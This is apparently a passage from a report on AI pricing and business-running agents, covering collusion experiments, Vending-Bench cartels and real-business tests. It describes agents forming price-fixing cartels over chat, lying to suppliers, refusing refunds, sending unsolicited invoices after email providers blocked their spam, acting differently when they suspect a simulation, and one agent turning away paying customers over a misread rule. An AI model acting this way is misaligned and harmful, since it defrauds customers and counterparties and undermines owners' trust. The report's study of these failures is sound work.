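Pairing a larger model with a smaller one had almost no effect on the final price, though the sellers took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. The larger model held a steady price early on, while the smaller one experimented before eventually matching it. Pairing a language model with a trained Q-learning seller, however, prevented stable high prices. The Q-learning seller kept changing its price whatever its rival did, and the language model cut its price to compete. At the end of these runs, the lower of the two prices was 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning seller had stopped learning and 8% above if it hadn't.

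Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These figures understate the markups because they all use 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, as the baseline, and the competitive price falls as more sellers join. The table corrects for this using the demand formula.

| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price for this number | Increase |
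|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Prices never settled with five sellers, so the figure for that case is the lowest price in the final round, and the average was higher. Buyers paid less with five sellers than with two, but not because competition had almost returned. The three-seller price is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers under this formula. The agents may have found it by experimenting or just agreed on a round number.

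With GPT-5-mini, sellers with unequal patience or data again charged less than equal ones, but buyers gained little. Two equally patient sellers charged 2.31 on average. The average fell to 2.00 when their patience differed and to 2.09 when they had unequal data, both above the monopoly price.

### Models from different companies

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested mixed markets with four sellers in September 2026. It used cheap models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

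| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Profit gain index |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 |
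| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT sellers earned little when they faced only each other because in most runs their prices drifted far above the monopoly price and drove customers away. Their prices never settled, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in most mixed markets too.

Much of the difference between the other models comes from their opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped, so markets with a Gemini seller tended to settle at higher prices. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit.

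When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini kept its price higher, averaging 1.85 to DeepSeek's 1.79, but DeepSeek earned more. After round 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. With so little retaliation, better software could profit in these markets. Lee calculates that if three sellers hold the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50.

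Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, show that much also depends on how a firm sets up its model. Their main market has two sellers of identical goods, and the cheaper one gets every customer, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. Language models kept prices high when they saw every past price, including the rival's, and set a new price each round. Prices fell close to the competitive level when the models instead saw only summaries of past results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose a set of prices and how often to use each.

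Bichler and colleagues used the two-seller market from the earlier experiments and changed parts of the set-up separately to see which mattered. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary made the most difference, while asking for a set of prices instead of a single one made little difference. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size.

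Firms may have a reason to switch to language models even if prices stay low. Over 2,000 rounds, Bichler and colleagues' language models took 71% to 72% of total profit against four conventional learning programs, mostly by undercutting the programs while they were still experimenting. Language models did worse against software that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. One such program took 71% of the profit against a language model over 300 rounds.

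### Whether variety protects buyers

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, but Lee finds no clear overall difference in profit between mixed and single-model markets. The profit gain index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance.

The studies disagree partly because they varied different things. Keppo and colleagues changed a seller's goal or the information it could see, which directly changes how it responds to a rival. Switching to another company's model, or to a smaller one, may leave that response much the same. Bichler and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since hiding a rival's prices also had a considerable effect in their experiments.

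Lee's mixed markets look worse for buyers when judged by profit than by price, because sellers that charge more than the monopoly price overcharge buyers but earn little. In all seven mixed markets, the average price was lower than the average across the matching single-model markets. The gap was 2 cents for Gemini with Claude and 67 cents when all four models competed.

A mix of models therefore probably helps buyers on average, but not in every case. Going by Lee's figures, the average price would probably rise from 1.51 to 1.82 if two sellers in an all-DeepSeek market switched to Gemini. A regulator trying to encourage variety would need to know how the models behave together, and Lee expects the ranking of models to change as companies release new ones.

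### Markets where agents can send messages

The agents in these experiments could communicate only through their prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which some groups also had a private channel. Three to eight agents bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximize its own profit. Groups with the private channel began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers.

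With no direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone is weak evidence, because sellers of identical goods who competed down to cost would also charge identical prices. Anthropic's short account omits the important figure, which is how far the matched prices were above the cost of 10.

In a 2025 experiment, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, language models acting as sellers in a simulated auction had an optional chat channel. Nobody told them to collude, but models from every major developer repeatedly used the chat to form cartels and set price floors. One agent wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle", because 63 was the highest bid from a buyer. The instructions gave the agents a single goal, to maximize cumulative profit, and described their role as purely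 execution, which may have discouraged them from considering whether the plan was legal.

Messages like these would make a legal case much easier, since they are direct evidence of an agreement. Closing the channel removes that evidence but doesn't necessarily lower prices, as the experiments without messaging show.

### Telling agents not to collude

A merchant cannot reliably tell whether a model colludes by asking it or by reading its written reasoning. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would collude, it replied that it would not help a seller collude and that doing so is illegal and unethical. In half of Lee's all-DeepSeek runs, the agents described prices near the competitive level as tacit collusion.

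The effect of an explicit instruction not to collude varied widely between studies. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average price charged by two patient GPT-5-mini sellers from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above their cost of 1. At that price, each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit. A firm that wanted only to obey the law would soon remove such an instruction, and regulators would find it hard to check whether it was still there.

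Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Garra first repeated Fish and colleagues' comparison of wordings. With the profit wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, but some stayed above the competitive level.

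### Penalties and published rules

Garra then tested two remedies that don't rely on the model following an instruction. One subtracted expected damages, which grew with the overcharge, from a seller's profit. In the earlier example, a seller that charges 6 instead of 4 sells 6 units and overcharges its customers by 12. If it must pay triple damages and has a 25% chance of getting caught, it can expect to lose 9 of its 36 in profit. That leaves 27, less than the 32 it would earn by competing. In Garra's experiment, this penalty brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the clear difference between the two wordings.

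The other remedy added a competing third seller that set its prices at random. It had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for a market with such a seller. Both remedies would be harder to apply outside the experiment, because a court would have to estimate the competitive price to calculate damages, and somebody would have to pay for the random seller's mistakes.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested published rules with automatic sanctions. In their markets, two firms decide how much of several products to make and collude by dividing the products between them. A public document lists the signs of coordination that count against a firm, the sanctions that follow, and how the firm can return to good standing. A separate program checks the public market results, applies only the listed sanctions and records each step in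 a permanent log. It doesn't change the firms' decisions.

Each condition ran 90 times, with pairs of models from the same company and from different companies. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules and in 5.6% with the published rules. A ban written into the models' instructions, without sanctions, produced no reliable improvement. A ban worked much better on GPT-5-mini, but the studies used different models, wordings and markets, so the reason for the difference can't be determined from them.

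The published rules may have worked somewhat less well than reported. Public signs of market division triggered the sanctions, and the researchers also used such signs to measure collusion. Some agents may have learned to avoid the signs without competing much harder. The system also needs an operator with power over every seller. An online marketplace could fill that role, but its commission may give it a reason to prefer high prices.

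## Language-model agents that run whole businesses

The sellers in those experiments usually chose only a price. A shop's manager also has to find suppliers and bargain with them, keep the shelves full, answer complaints and decide how to deal with nearby competitors. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has language models do all of this in simulations and real businesses. Most of the public evidence about such agents comes from its tests, so that evidence depends heavily on how one company designs its markets and classifies its results.

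### A vending machine for a simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The model searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and collects the cash. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, more than fits in a model's context window, so the model also has tools for notes and reminders.

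Andon Labs made the simulation unfriendly on purpose. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to substitute different goods, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds.

The instructions tell the model that its primary goal is to maximize profits and its bank balance over the year, and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a blunter instruction: "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". Neither instruction limits how the model may get the money.

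In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one only on its own balance. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that in the July 2026 round the agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. Arena customers almost always buy the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a model that doesn't reach an agreement with its rivals faces intense price competition.

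### Cartels from February to September 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record when operating alone, with an average of $8,018. In the Arena, it persuaded three rivals to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Andon Labs later wrote that this model and two that followed it had also lied about paying refunds and used their control over a rival's supplies to dictate that rival's prices.

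Opus 4.8, tested in May, fixed prices less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other conduct. But it still raised its main drink prices by about 34% after one agreement, and it threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to agreed prices. It also ran its business less well than Opus 4.7. It paid about twice as much for its stock, and in one run it sent over $9,000 to a supplier selling an overpriced "membership".

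Cartels returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Fable 5 proposed every price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. Because five games are few, Andon Labs also ran a separate set of business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so they probably do differ. Part of the gap may come from Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination. Despite its price agreements, Fable 5 finished behind both rivals in the Arena.

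In July, Claude Opus 5 competed in a vending simulation against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

Opus 5's much-quoted balance of $11,182 is its average from running a machine alone, but Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both present it as the result of this competitive round. That makes it look as though Opus 5 set a record by colluding. In the Arena, it ended with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

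Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (late September 2026) reports the latest Arena round, in which none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | About $7,000 |
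| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | About $7,400 |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 |

The three September models ended with about $26,600 between them, roughly 50% more than the three July models, which did collude. Final balances are therefore a poor guide to who colluded or to what collusion cost customers. The difference doesn't show that cartels lose money, because Kimi K3 was weak and the September models may have bought their stock more cheaply.

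### Whether the stated goal calls for this conduct

Fixing prices serves the goal of making money as long as the agreement holds. In an invented example, two vending machines stand side by side, and each can of soda costs the machine's owner $1. People buy 60 cans a day from whichever machine is cheaper, or 30 from each if the prices are equal. Each owner makes a profit of $6 a day if a price war brings both prices down to $1.20, and $45 a day if both charge $2.50.

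Breaking the agreement serves the goal even more directly, since it takes no cooperation. A machine that drops to $2.40 sells all 60 cans and earns $84, which is $39 more than it would earn by keeping to the agreement. If its rival responds with a price war at $1.20, the first day wipes out that gain and every further day adds to the loss. The threat of a price war can therefore keep both machines to the agreement. But unlike the Q-learning sellers in the earlier simulations, these agents face a known final round, which in theory should make a cartel break down.

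Breaking the agreements was dishonest towards the other sellers, but it saves the customers in this example 10 cents a can. Competition law relies on cartel members being tempted to break their agreements. Press accounts, however, treat the broken agreements as further misconduct.

Deception is harder to establish, because models often misremember prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 met that test. It was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had just refused to give it. The new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it reduced the prices it had actually paid by about a fifth and claimed that a previous distributor had charged those lower prices for months.

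The other September models cheated in different ways. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments and refused most customer refunds.

All of this adds to the balance, at least in a simulation where the consequences are mild. A real wholesaler might ask for the rival quote in writing or stop dealing with the shop, and a customer who doesn't get a refund can dispute the charge with the bank. But the goal doesn't require any of it. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest balance on the leaderboard at $15,515, never lied. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena, and *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) describes its tactics as clean. The article's source for this is the head of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs also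 found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

The objective is still misspecified. The owner of a vending machine wants money they can legally keep and suppliers who will continue to do business with them, and a bank balance on one date measures neither. More capable models don't reliably fix this. GPT-6 Sol made about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Models also have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, about four times the best model's balance.

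### Playing to win in a game

A model that lies to a simulated wholesaler in Vending-Bench might deal honestly with a real one, just as people who bluff at poker don't necessarily cheat their customers at work. Nobody loses real money in the benchmark, and telling a model to "do whatever it takes" comes close to asking it to be ruthless.

The prompt can't be the whole explanation, though. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 had the same task, and one joined a cartel in every game while the other joined none. Anthropic's training must account for much of that difference. The comparison doesn't show how much misconduct would remain if the owner added a sentence asking the model to obey the law and deal honestly. That would be easy to test, and the result would be more useful to a business than another round with the same instructions.

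The models' awareness of the simulation is harder to deal with. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers "are part of the simulation anyway". In another, it ruled out price fixing as unethical and illegal even in a simulation, then later proposed it as something that could pass for "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude on the grounds that this was probably against the rules, which Andon Labs reads as fear of punishment. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. The pricing experiments showed that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acts, so these passages are better evidence that the models noticed the simulation than of their motives.

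This awareness makes the good results as unreliable as the bad ones. In a real shop, a model might cheat less if it had cheated because it expected no one to get hurt, but it might also join cartels if it had turned them down because it suspected a test. The September models' clean record on price fixing is therefore encouraging but not much of a guarantee.

Andon Labs also noticed that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect. That would be worrying if true, but one refusal is weak evidence, and the model may just recognize insurance fraud as a crime more readily.

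### Invoices to real strangers

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a test by a different company, Bottleneck Labs, avoids two of these objections. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models a computer, a bank account with $300, an email address and 72 hours. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now", and the models dealt with real people.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that audits publicly available code, and emailed the code's owners until one email provider capped its messages and another blocked it. It then switched to sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails a customer whenever a seller issues one. It sent 50 invoices, for $12,350 in total, to people who had ordered nothing. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". xAI's Grok 4.5 collected the addresses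 of job seekers from an online forum and emailed them to promote a résumé service. One recipient said the emails came about three times a day. When it reached its own email limit, it also switched to invoices, for $81.

Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and voided the invoices. No customer paid any of the seven agents, which spent about $360 of their capital in addition to about $2,800 in computing. Almost all of the agents put themselves to sleep for most of the 72 hours.

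Part of this is incompetence, and a better agent would have found a customer. But incompetence doesn't explain the invoices, since both models treated a limit on spam as a delivery problem to get around. A more capable agent with the same goal might write invoices that more people pay by mistake. Only two of the seven models did this, and one short run per model can't show how often any of them would do it again.

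In December 2026 Andon Labs published a similar test with stricter rules. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
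| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing almost nothing. It spent $65 per business on ads and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. This was the best available way to protect the money over 77 hours, but nobody puts $1,000 into a new business just to get it back three days later. The time limit made the goal a poor match for what an owner wants, so the agent that followed the goal most closely was the least useful to an owner.

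Fable 5.2 made nearly all the sales, but lost money doing so. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the business with the most revenue, a printer of same-day funeral programs, also had the largest loss of all 15. It took in $338 from two sales and lost $503. The reported misconduct was milder than in Bottleneck Labs' test. Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have, while Fable refused to give a false birth date. The explicit rules may have helped, but the models were also newer, so comparing the two tests can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the models.

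### An agent that was too obliging

The first of these real shops failed in the opposite way. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It too had instructions to generate profits, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money because it was too accommodating. Customers talked it into discounts and free items, and it offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. According to Radio Royal, it also once promised to meet customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

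The goal was much the same as in Vending-Bench, so it can't explain why one agent gave stock away and another refused refunds. Developers train chat models to help whoever is talking to them, and in a shop that person is the customer, who wants lower prices than the owner does. This resembles a conflict of interest, except that the agent gained nothing. Later models may give in less easily, but simulated customers are also much less persistent than office workers who have learned that they can talk the agent into giving things away.

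A second phase of Project Vend went better. IntuitionLabs points out that this phase introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can say which change helped.

Anthropic's Project Deal tested bargaining instead of shopkeeping. Agents acting for 69 people made 186 deals, and the people with stronger models got better terms. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a used lamp and a buyer would pay up to $60. Any price in between leaves both better off, so a buyer with a weak agent still gets the lamp and may never learn that a stronger agent would have saved $10. In the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, by contrast, pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely moved the final price. The smaller model in those experiments could copy its rival's posted price, but a haggling agent can't see the other side's limit.

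### Agents that businesses already use

Andon Labs has added more real shops since then. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales. The agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and people restock the machines for a fee. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the project had moved on to AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. These are still demonstrations by a company whose business is testing AI.

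The agents that ordinary firms use for selling, such as Meta's business agents, have a narrower job. They answer customers and complete some sales, while people at the firm still choose suppliers and decide how to treat competitors. That removes most opportunities for the conduct seen in Vending-Bench, though an agent could still promise a customer something the firm can't deliver in order to win a sale.

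The ad-buying software with documented large-scale use is still the platforms' own autobidders, and a language-model agent that advertises becomes another of their customers. All 12 sales in Andon Labs' December test came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of its clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people, so it paid for more than twice as many clicks per sale. A new shop has hardly any customers who would have come without the ads, so the ads probably caused nearly every sale credited to them. An agent running an established shop would have to work out how many of the credited sales the ads caused, as eBay did, but a goal of maximizing reported sales would give it no reason to try.
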